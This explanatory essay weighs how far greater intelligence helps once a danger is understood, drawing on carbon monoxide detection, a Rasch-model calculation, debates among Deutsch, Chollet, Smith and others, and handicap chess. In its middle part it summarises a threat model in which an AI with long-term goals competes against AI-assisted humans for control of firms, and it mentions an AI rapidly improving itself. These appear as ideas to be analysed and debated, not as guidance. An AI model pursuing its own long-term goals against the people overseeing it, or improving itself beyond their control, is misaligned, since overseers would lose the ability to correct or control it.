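# How much advantage greater intelligence gives once a problem is understood

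## What it means to understand a problem, and where ability can still matter

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems. People differ in it, and some machines now reason better than most people at many tasks. More intelligence often makes people safer. A cleverer doctor should miss fewer illnesses, and a cleverer guard should miss fewer intruders. But much of what keeps people from harm is knowledge that somebody worked out long ago and anybody can now use. For example, people don't need to know chemistry to leave the house when a gas alarm sounds. How much extra intelligence helps once such knowledge exists varies a great deal from one danger to another.

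Here, a problem is understood when people have a correct account of how it works and can tell an instance of it from a harmless case. Scholars disagree about whether comprehension stops growing at some level of intelligence. The advantage of greater intelligence is easier to measure in particular fields: handicap chess, learned skills, medical danger signs, forecasts of world events, weather, software flaws, encryption and deception.

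### Four steps in dealing with a threat

Carbon monoxide is a good everyday example because so little about it remains in dispute. Faulty boilers and stoves give it off, as do charcoal braziers lit indoors. It has no colour or smell. It binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so the body runs short of oxygen even though the victim is still breathing.

Dealing with a threat like carbon monoxide takes four steps. First, someone has to discover that a fire can poison people without visible smoke. Second, someone has to recognise that a particular headache in a particular kitchen comes from the gas. Third, someone has to find a response, such as getting everyone outside, shutting off the boiler and giving oxygen. Fourth, people have to carry out that response, which is harder than it sounds because the gas confuses those who need to walk to the door. The discovery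 has already been made, but ability can still improve the other three steps. With carbon monoxide, the response is so simple that most of the difficulty lies in recognition.

Carbon monoxide poisoning is hard to recognise without instruments. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* notes that the gas is nicknamed the "great imitator" and mentions a study in which 3 to 5 per cent of emergency-room patients had an exposure that nobody had recognised at the scene. Early symptoms look like flu or food poisoning, according to the medical review *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*. A standard pulse oximeter, the clip usually placed on a patient's finger, can show a normal reading in a poisoned patient because it does not distinguish haemoglobin that carries oxygen from haemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide.

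A sharper doctor has an advantage in diagnosing carbon monoxide exposure. *Screening patients for unintentional carbon monoxide exposure in the Emergency Department* ranks clinical suspicion, the readiness to think of the gas at all, as the most important factor in diagnosis. But that advantage would shrink if staff followed the paper's recommendations to ask whether anyone else in the home has symptoms, ask whether the symptoms ease outdoors, and test the blood early.

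A household carbon monoxide detector narrows the gap between more and less intelligent people much further. Its sensor responds directly to the gas, and the alarm depends on both concentration and time. It sounds within minutes at 400 parts per million but much later at 100, so that a little cigarette smoke doesn't set it off. Two people of very different intelligence, each with a working alarm, would learn of a leak equally quickly. Designing the detector took ability, but its owners only need to buy it and replace it when the sensor wears out.

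### Three things that can level off

The advantage of greater ability levels off when more ability adds little. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other, because they may be referring to comprehension, accuracy, or the chance of beating an opponent.

Comprehension is how fully someone understands the way something works. An adult can learn everything about noughts and crosses in an afternoon, and a genius will know no more. Accuracy is how often someone's judgements are right, and it can keep improving after comprehension no longer does. Everyone who can do long multiplication understands it, but some people make fewer mistakes than others.

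Accuracy can also stop improving because the available information is limited. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Someone who knows this can be right 70 per cent of the time by always calling heads, and no reasoner, however capable, can do better with the same information. The remaining 30 per cent error is called irreducible uncertainty. A high-speed camera filming the toss might reduce it by providing new information.

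The chance of beating an opponent depends on the gap in ability between the two sides. Two chess players may both know every rule, and one may still lose every game. If both improve by the same amount, neither gains much. Some opponents also adapt to the defender's methods. A burglar who hears about an alarm looks for a window without a sensor, whereas carbon monoxide stays the same after a household installs one. So even a sound argument that understanding levels off wouldn't settle whether the chance of winning does too.

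### What to leave out of "ability"

It is easy to confuse an actor's intelligence with its other sources of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then realizing that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had authority over millions of people, and Patel argues that real-world power comes more from the trust and authority that make others collaborate than from brilliant scheming.

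Information, speed, numbers and tools must also be separated from reasoning capacity. A mediocre doctor with a blood test result can make a better diagnosis than a brilliant one without it, and a hundred inspectors will check more boilers in a day than one. Neither example measures the value of reasoning capacity. The useful quantity is the ability gap, which is the difference in reasoning capacity between two people, two machines, or a person and a machine when both have the same information and tools.

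Machines complicate this because they tend to have several advantages at once. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists the advantages that grow with computing power, including faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, exact copying of a system together with its accumulated experience, and rapid sharing of that experience between copies. The report's rough yardstick for superintelligence, which combines these advantages, is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That is a sensible yardstick for what such a system could do to the world, but it is little help in working out whether the system would spot a known danger more reliably than one competent person with the same instruments.

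The line between ability and tools is not clear, though. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, counts processing speed and unlimited memory as advantages "besides intelligence", and thinks people can mostly get them from external aids. Smith doubts that they can, because people in a group have to share what they know through conversation, while a machine can hold an enormous, diffuse pattern in memory all at once. If Smith is right, a big enough working memory would let a reasoner recognise things that no team with notebooks could, and classing that memory as ability or as a tool would be rather arbitrary. Any report of a measured advantage should therefore state what the two sides had in common.

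In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave stronger and weaker language models almost everything they needed for a task except ability. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the named words supplied the plan, so only execution was left, which Sinha and colleagues define as carrying out the steps in the plan.

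All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of those tested had less than an even chance of getting through turn 15 without an error, and smaller models generally failed sooner. Larger models kept an advantage even though every model had a complete plan and all the knowledge it needed. Taking a majority vote over several answers gave only marginal gains. Step-by-step reasoning helped far more: one model could not chain four steps in a single turn without it, but its reasoning version managed over 100. A pocket calculator would have made the differences between models irrelevant. These are 2025 models and the lengths are well out of date, but the comparison between sizes is still informative.

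### Finding and checking

Finding a solution can be much harder than checking one that somebody else has offered. A lock with three ten-digit dials may take a thousand tries to open, but anyone can test a proposed combination in one. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in the formal language of Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof mechanically. Very few people could have found such proofs, but an ordinary computer can check them. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, says AI does so well at coding and mathematics partly because they are "tractably verifiable".

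Recognition can involve both thinking of a possibility and checking it. The emergency doctor's blood test is a good check, but somebody has to think of carbon monoxide before anyone orders it. The 3 to 5 per cent are missed when nobody does. An alarm helps so much because it checks all the time, whether or not anyone has thought of the gas.

### A model with numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see where ability matters. Let *a* be a reasoner's ability and *d* the difficulty of recognising a particular instance, both on the same scale, and let the chance of recognising it be

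1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. It climbs towards 1 as ability pulls ahead and sinks towards 0 as it falls behind. Psychologists use this formula to score tests and call it the Rasch model; *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes it as the simplest of the models that infer people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits nearly the same curve to AI systems, with an extra term for how widely the tasks within a benchmark vary, and concedes that no single number really captures what a system can do.

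Here are two reasoners, one with an ability of 1 and one with an ability of 3.

| Difficulty | Chance at a = 1 | Chance at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (easy) | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 2 (middling) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 8 (very hard) | 0.0009 | 0.007 |

The more able reasoner gains about half a percentage point on the easy instance and 46 points on the medium one. On the very hard one, both reasoners almost always fail. But the odds of success rise by the same factor, about 7.4, in every row. So whether the benefit of ability "levels off" depends partly on whether we measure success in percentage points or odds. The units of ability are also a convention because, as *Artificiality's First Exam* points out, the choice of scale for a hidden quantity is arbitrary.

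The low chances of success in the bottom row rise sharply if each reasoner can make many attempts and the results are easy to check. With 100 independent attempts and a reliable way to tell when one has worked, the weaker reasoner has about a 0.09 chance of succeeding at least once, and the stronger has about a 0.49 chance. With 1,000 attempts, the weaker reasoner's chance rises to 0.60, which is higher than the stronger's chance with 100. Extra attempts can make up for lower ability in this way only if someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

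An adaptive opponent can also change how much ability matters by making the problem harder. If a forger improves until the difficulty of detecting the forgeries rises from −4 to 2, the weaker inspector's chance of detecting one drops from near certainty to 0.27, while the stronger inspector's drops only to 0.73. The stronger inspector's greater ability made almost no difference against the old forgeries, but it makes a large difference against the new ones.

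The top row matters more than it seems to when the danger is a one-miss threat, one that does its harm if a single instance among many goes unrecognised. Suppose 100 independent instances arrive, all at difficulty −4. The weaker reasoner has about a 0.993 chance of recognising each one, so its chance of missing none is about 0.51. For the stronger reasoner, the chance of missing none is about 0.91. A difference of half a percentage point per case becomes 40 points over the series. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases at which the chance of a clean record falls to one half. The formula is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of getting each case right, and it gives roughly 103 cases for the weaker reasoner and 760 for the stronger.

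The abilities and difficulties in this illustration are assumed, not measured, and the result depends heavily on treating the instances as independent. If the 100 instances are ten patterns that each come up ten times, and a reasoner who sees through a pattern once sees through it every time, the chances of making no mistakes are 0.94 and 0.99. If all 100 are the same pattern, the chances return to 0.993 and 0.999, and the advantage falls from 40 points to less than one.

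In practice, repeated attempts do tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of AI agents that the evaluation group METR ran several times on each task. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) includes a correlation between repeated runs in its statistical model of such data. These runs repeat the same task, so the evidence applies most directly to threats that recur in the same form.

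The calculation also assumes that the hundredth case is no harder than the first. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, but Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves behind that revision are not enough to tell whether the rate falls, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same declining curve. In Zhao's four experiments on two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the early steps that the shorter and longer versions shared. People may well differ, and Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better with practice.

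Small shifts like this matter a great deal over a long series of cases. If each of the 100 independent cases had a difficulty of −2 instead of −4, the weaker reasoner would still recognise 95 per cent of them, but its chance of recognising all 100 would be under 1 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the stronger reasoner.

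## Does comprehension level off? The arguments on each side

In the calculations above, both reasoners knew what they were looking for and differed only in how often they recognised it. A much more capable reasoner might also understand a danger in ways that nobody else could follow. Several writers have argued that this can't happen, or that it would make little practical difference. Some of their reasons concern accuracy or the chance of winning rather than comprehension, so answering one may not answer the others.

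### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that no possible being could grasp ideas that people are inherently unable to grasp. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he reasons roughly like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program.
2. Hardware can therefore limit a person's thinking only through speed and memory.
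3. Technology can extend both, because people could use whatever makes another being think faster.
4. So any explanation that another being can grasp is within people's reach too.

In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine is "universal", meaning that with the right instructions on its tape it can imitate all the others. Computer scientists call any system that can do this Turing-complete, and surprisingly simple systems qualify. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each store a little information and change according to their neighbours. Some of these grids can imitate any computer, given enough cells. Once a system is Turing-complete, what it can compute is limited by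 the resources of the whole system, however simple each part may be.

Deutsch's claim is about every individual, but Barak and Edelman think groups of people crossed a similar threshold. Language, printing and the Internet let people combine many limited minds, and science then raised economic output about 10,000-fold with the same brains that hunter-gatherers had. On this view, Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and had more knowledge to build on.

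Their best evidence is probably quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but is now taught to undergraduates. The same may be true of discoveries by machines. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and Noahpinion reports that the mathematician Terence Tao turned to AI for help understanding the solution. If such help generally works, people can understand much that they could never have found.

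The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that human comprehension has limits. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, and perhaps extraterrestrials comprehend something that people can't. Deutsch answers that any special piece of brain needed for such an idea would itself be a kind of computer, and that an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could do its job.

The weak point is the condition "enough time and memory". In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen grants that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same point about people who can't learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal, they could simulate the mathematician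 John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The person moving the symbols still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

Long explanations also take a long time to follow. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. A single 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. At five seconds a step, an argument with a billion steps would take someone about 158 years to read, even if every step were easy. People get round this by summarising, so they don't have to reread all of arithmetic before doing algebra. A lot therefore depends on whether the thing to be understood has a short summary, which Turing's result doesn't guarantee.

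Deutsch could reply that he is talking about adding hardware to the mind itself, so that an augmented person would really understand. Perhaps they would, but there would then be a gap in ability between people with the added hardware and people without it. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that an ordinary computer's finite memory doesn't matter because its users aren't running into the limits. That is fair for the computer, but the dispute is about whether people run into their own limits.

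The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a more practical objection. In the National Adult Literacy Survey, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that so many people can't all have defective hardware, so the obstacle must be their "software", meaning roughly what they have learned and what they want to learn. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, and Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat them might explain the correlation.

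That might be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because its supporters can blame culture or motivation for any failure to learn. It also makes little difference in practice, because if stopping a threat requires linear algebra, a guard who could learn it but never will is no more useful than one who can't.

The objection about effort is weaker for problems that people already understand. Somebody has already grasped the explanation, and others can usually learn it with much less effort than it took to find. Universality matters more for dangers that nobody has explained yet.

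### Chollet's ball

François Chollet argues that intelligence has a limit, and his argument doesn't depend on unlimited time. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing does very little. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound, but his argument implies that even the smartest machine would have only a modest advantage over them in intelligence itself.

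Chollet set out his view of intelligence in a 2019 paper. According to the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), he thinks a really intelligent system has to handle general tasks, not just specific ones such as chess. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, describes intelligence as converting experience into models that work in new situations. On this view, someone who learns to recognise a poisonous plant from two examples converts experience more efficiently than someone who needs fifty.

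A ratio like this does have a maximum, because no learner can extract more information from two examples than they contain. According to Towell, the optimal method is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2^−*n*, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then bases its predictions on the weighted total. No real computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish.

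But a bound can exist without people being near it. Physics also limits how much of a fire's heat an engine can turn into work, and early steam engines managed only about 1 per cent. As evidence that people are close, Towell cites their scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles with only a few examples each. The AI systems in the comparison scored much lower. Such leads over machines tend not to last, and the comparison doesn't measure how far either people or the machines were from the best possible learner.

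The LessWrong post *Why do people think humans are stupid* gives a reason to expect the opposite. Slightly less intelligent hominids lived for millions of years without building a civilisation, so the first species to build one was presumably just barely intelligent enough. That would put people at the bottom of the useful range of intelligence. However, people with roughly modern brains also went without cities for well over 100,000 years, so intelligence can't have been the only thing missing. Still, if evolution stopped at "good enough", that level is unlikely to be close to the mathematical limit.

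People also make elementary mistakes when they have all the information in front of them. Yudkowsky mentions the Wason selection task. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. But most people accept the answer once they hear it, so they do come to understand the problem despite their poor first attempt.

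Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but objects to the rest of the argument. One objection uses the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best across all possible problems. Towell infers that human intelligence is "round" only for the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced. The theorem does not establish this, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the real world has plenty of patterns.

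The better objection concerns working memory, which Chollet expects external aids to extend. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to relate them a few at a time. If a person can hold about seven items in mind, which is Towell's figure, there are roughly 1.5 × 10^15 possible sets of seven variables. Checking one set a second would take about 47 million years and could still miss a pattern that depends on eight variables together.

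Such patterns are easy to construct. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of ten switches are on, and each switch is on half the time. Someone who watches only nine of the switches learns nothing about whether the alarm will sound. But once somebody has worked out the rule, a child can apply it by counting. Patterns stay difficult when they involve many variables and can't be stated briefly.

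Protein folding may be a case where understanding a mechanism isn't enough to predict its result. Scientists know a good deal about the forces that fold a protein, but after decades of work they still couldn't reliably predict its shape from its sequence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, learned to do this, and researchers can check its predictions in the laboratory even though they can't follow how it reached them.

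### Does a longer view make ability less useful?

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that irreducible uncertainty grows the further ahead anyone tries to predict, until the most sophisticated forecast is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb. Because strategies for companies and countries depend on such predictions, Barak and Edelman conclude that a great advantage in processing information would be worth much less in long-range strategy than in engineering. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, similarly predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

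Barak and Edelman also object to the usual picture of machines competing against unaided people. They consider instead a contest between people helped by AIs with short-term goals and an AI with long-term goals, which may have short-term helpers of its own. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A ten-year plan to raise a company's value is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until it has been carried out.

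Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. An adviser in the first firm can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will win market share. The second firm would gain an advantage only from strategies that nobody could explain this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such elaborate strategies would work in an unpredictable world, or that a board of directors would follow one blindly.

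A reader notes in a comment under the essay that the AI needs only one such strategy to work. But I think the more serious problem is that strategists don't have to predict the distant future. They can correct course as they go, and a better strategist may make better corrections. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann that unstable processes are the ones we shall control. Barak and Edelman could answer that each correction is a short-term task, and that people would have AI help with it too. In that case, the outcome depends on who has better AI help and acts on it sooner, and the length of the plan doesn't matter much.

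Part of their argument is also out of date. They were writing when GPT-3 was current and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that reason at length.

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who had taken cognitive tests for the army. The table below gives average scores, and its middle column shows how many standard deviations each is above the general average. A man one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 per cent of the others.

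| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
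| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders mostly earn more than the professionals but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies are choosing leaders badly, given how much companies pay them.

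The table is evidence against the idea that these jobs depend almost entirely on ability, but it is very weak evidence about whether more ability would help. Suppose that suitability for running a large company correlates at 0.25 with cognitive ability, and that companies pick the most suitable person in every thousand. The people they pick will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, and therefore about 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 in ability, which is the figure in the table. Yet in this model each extra standard deviation of ability adds the same amount to suitability, however high ability goes.

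The high scores of doctors are just as hard to interpret. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors would score well even if the cleverest of them treated patients no better than the rest. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company. This may be because ability matters more in larger companies, which presumably need planning that involves more people and longer periods, or because larger companies can be more selective. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the results of more and less able people in the same job.

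### Small advantages that compound

Branwen's essay is a reply to people who use computational complexity, the study of how quickly the cost of solving a problem grows with its size, to argue that superhuman AI would change little. Branwen reconstructs their argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. Most tasks that matter are of kinds whose cost grows very steeply with size.
2. So even the best reasoner can solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals.
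3. Slightly larger versions bring only slightly greater rewards.
4. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long run.

The conclusion that greater intelligence has small consequences follows from the premises, but Branwen thinks every premise is doubtful or false. Complexity results often concern exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer or a method that works in most cases is usually enough. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, so one reasoner can work a thousand times faster than another even if difficulty grows equally steeply for both.

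The third and fourth premises matter more here, because they would make the advantage level off even if the first two were wrong. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Their ratings imply an expected score of 94 per cent per game for Komodo, and if that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The match figure is rough because real games can be drawn. Repetition adds more to a small edge. Someone with a 52 per cent chance of winning each independent round will win the majority of 1,000 rounds about 89 per cent of the time.

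Two competitors can therefore be almost equally accurate on each decision while one is far more likely to win overall. This requires many rounds, and luck that varies from one round to the next. A 52 per cent chance of winning does not grow in a single election, or in a fight that ends with the first serious mistake.

Branwen also uses animals to argue that returns to intelligence can diminish without levelling off. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly eleven times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. People have about 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet people still ended up in control of the planet. In a parable at the end of the essay, a worm with 302 neurons argues that maze-solving gets harder so quickly that a larger brain would be a waste of food.

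Yudkowsky uses human evolution to make a more quantitative case. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking had stopped helping at some point, any mutation that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains, just as people who already have enough light spend less on lighting when bulbs improve. Hominid brains grew instead. The fossil record also shows no sign that each improvement took evolution far longer than the last. Yudkowsky concludes that returns to intelligence were still substantial on the way up to the human level, and sees no reason why they should collapse just above it. An AI that used its gains to improve itself further could then quickly become much more intelligent than humans.

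Yudkowsky himself discusses the most serious objection, which is that much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate and which a species can acquire only once. Barak and Edelman think this mattered more than the gap between individual brains. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed them all. His doubt seems reasonable, though it is a guess about thresholds nobody has seen. He also concedes that there has been no strong recent pressure for larger brains, since Neanderthals may have had bigger ones than modern humans.

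Thinking harder can't replace observation. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Thinking harder also isn't enough to recognise a known danger when doing so depends on a fact nobody has measured.

### Regularities that nobody can state

Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, most directly challenges the idea that comprehension levels off near the human level. Some parts of the world follow simple laws that fit in a textbook, and others are too chaotic for anyone to predict for long. Smith suggests that still others may follow what he calls "cloud laws", which are real regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. A machine with a large enough working memory could use them anyway, so he doubts that teams of people could match it.

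Smith's main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it, with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone discovering the rules. Smith suggests that economics, turbulence and plasma behaviour might turn out to be similar, though nobody has yet shown that they are.

The language example also supports the other side. Children learn to speak without being able to state the rules, so people use at least one cloud law well. Another of Smith's examples is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. No employee knows the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Towell thinks a hunch is often a pattern of this kind, as when a mechanic senses that an engine is about to fail but can't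 explain why. So an experienced person may recognise a danger without being able to describe it, and the machine's advantage would come partly from having seen far more cases.

A commenter on Noahpinion argues that people often don't need to know the law that governs a system to control it. Engineers control most machines without a detailed model, using simple feedback that responds quickly to deviations, as a thermostat does. This works for dangers that build up gradually and leave time to react, but it doesn't help when the first deviation is the disaster.

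### Evidence that would separate the positions

Deutsch and Smith should expect different results when people are taught a machine's method. Suppose a system recognises some kind of danger better than experts who have the same information. Researchers could teach people the best available explanation of its method, whether from the machine or anyone else, and test them on new cases with plenty of time and paper. If they caught up, the machine's advantage would have been in finding the explanation. If a gap remained after good teaching and grew as machines improved, that would favour Smith. Mathematical proofs would be a biased test because their authors can write them down step by step, so predictions like AlphaFold's would be fairer.

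Testing Chollet's claim requires tasks for which the best possible performance can be calculated. For example, a learner might see coloured balls drawn from one of several urns and have to guess which urn it was. Probability theory gives the highest success rate anyone could achieve after each draw. Chollet would look right about where the bound lies if people stayed close to that rate as the tasks gained more interacting variables, but Towell would look right if people fell steadily behind it even with notebooks.

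Testing Barak and Edelman's claim would require planners of different ability who have the same advisers and the same information. If the claim is right, the gap between their results should shrink as the plans get longer. Real companies are poor subjects for this test because each has only one history, but researchers could replay a business simulation hundreds of times.

Physics may provide a test of Deutsch's view. OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, and explained how it did so and why it chose the problem, would count as generally intelligent. Deutsch agreed that it would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. On his view, physicists should then be able to learn the theory. If many of them tried for years and failed, that would be strong evidence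 against him, although he could still attribute the failure to their software.

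## Chess with a handicap: both sides know the rules and one is far stronger

Board games are good for measuring how much ability helps, because both players can know all the rules and the results are easy to count. In some games, extra ability doesn't help.

### When neither side makes mistakes

A careful adult playing noughts and crosses will draw every time against another careful adult, or against the most intelligent being imaginable. This can be shown by working backwards from finished games, which are wins, draws or losses. One move before the end, the player to move picks the best result available, so that position has a definite value too. Repeating this step back to the empty board shows that its value is a draw. A player who never makes a move that lowers the value of their position therefore can't lose, so the stronger player's chance of winning can't be higher than the weaker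 player's chance of making a mistake.

Researchers have solved much larger games by computer. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and dozens of computers worked on it almost continuously from 1989 until *Checkers is solved* (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A flawless player therefore cannot beat another flawless player (IEEE Spectrum, *Checkers Solved*, 2007). *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved the same for Othello, which has about 10^28 positions.

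The chance of winning levels off in these games, but understanding may keep growing. Nobody can hold the solution to Othello in their head, but a beginner who copied the moves of Takizawa's software couldn't lose to anyone, even without understanding them.

*How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, 2026) describes an algorithm that would find a strategy for never losing at chess, if one exists, but chess is too big for the algorithm to finish in a practical amount of time. Most experts expect that such a strategy exists. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that proper play on both sides should end in a draw, although 75 per cent of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, less than 25 per cent of the slow games had a winner. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the change to modern players making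 far fewer mistakes.

Correspondence chess probably comes closest to perfect play. Players have days to think about a move, and the rules let them use engines, which are programs that search for the best move. The correspondence chess league CCLA lists the results of the world championship finals, and draws have gradually taken over:

| Final | Years | Games drawn (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26 |
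| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43 |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68 |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75 |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5 |

The few remaining wins are weak evidence of skill. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, so at most four of the other 120 games had a winner. The champion, Jon Edwards, finished with two more wins than losses, and he says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. The 33rd final had produced 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. A month later it had nine wins, but another member explained in Uski's (2023) forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, that a competitor had died. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54 per cent of its games, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament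 Commissioner*.

Edwards also ran a modern engine on the games he had won in earlier decades and found serious errors in almost all of them. Players used to win because their opponents made mistakes that neither side could see. When everyone has an engine to find such mistakes, a cleverer player has very little left to exploit.

Engines playing against themselves show the same pattern. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a forum post by Jouni, reports a test in which Stockfish, the leading engine, drew 98 per cent of its games against itself, and 100 per cent with twice as much time. This doesn't prove that chess is a draw with perfect play, because two copies of one program have the same weaknesses.

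Organisers of correspondence chess are trying to produce winners again. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) estimates that about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are draws, and describes a tournament that will score some draws higher than others. Another event starts its games from unbalanced openings, and a participant quoted in *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) looks forward to hardly any draws.

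### An extra queen against Stockfish

A handicap, which chess players call "odds", is a much larger imbalance. The stronger player starts without some of their pieces, so the weaker player begins in a position they may well be able to win with perfect play. The handicap that makes a match even measures the gap in ability.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played the chess engine Stockfish at several handicaps. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 per cent. titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. Those ratings would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. With an extra queen, they won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering their queen. With two extra bishops, they won two of the four games they describe. With an extra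 rook, they took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. They also played a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

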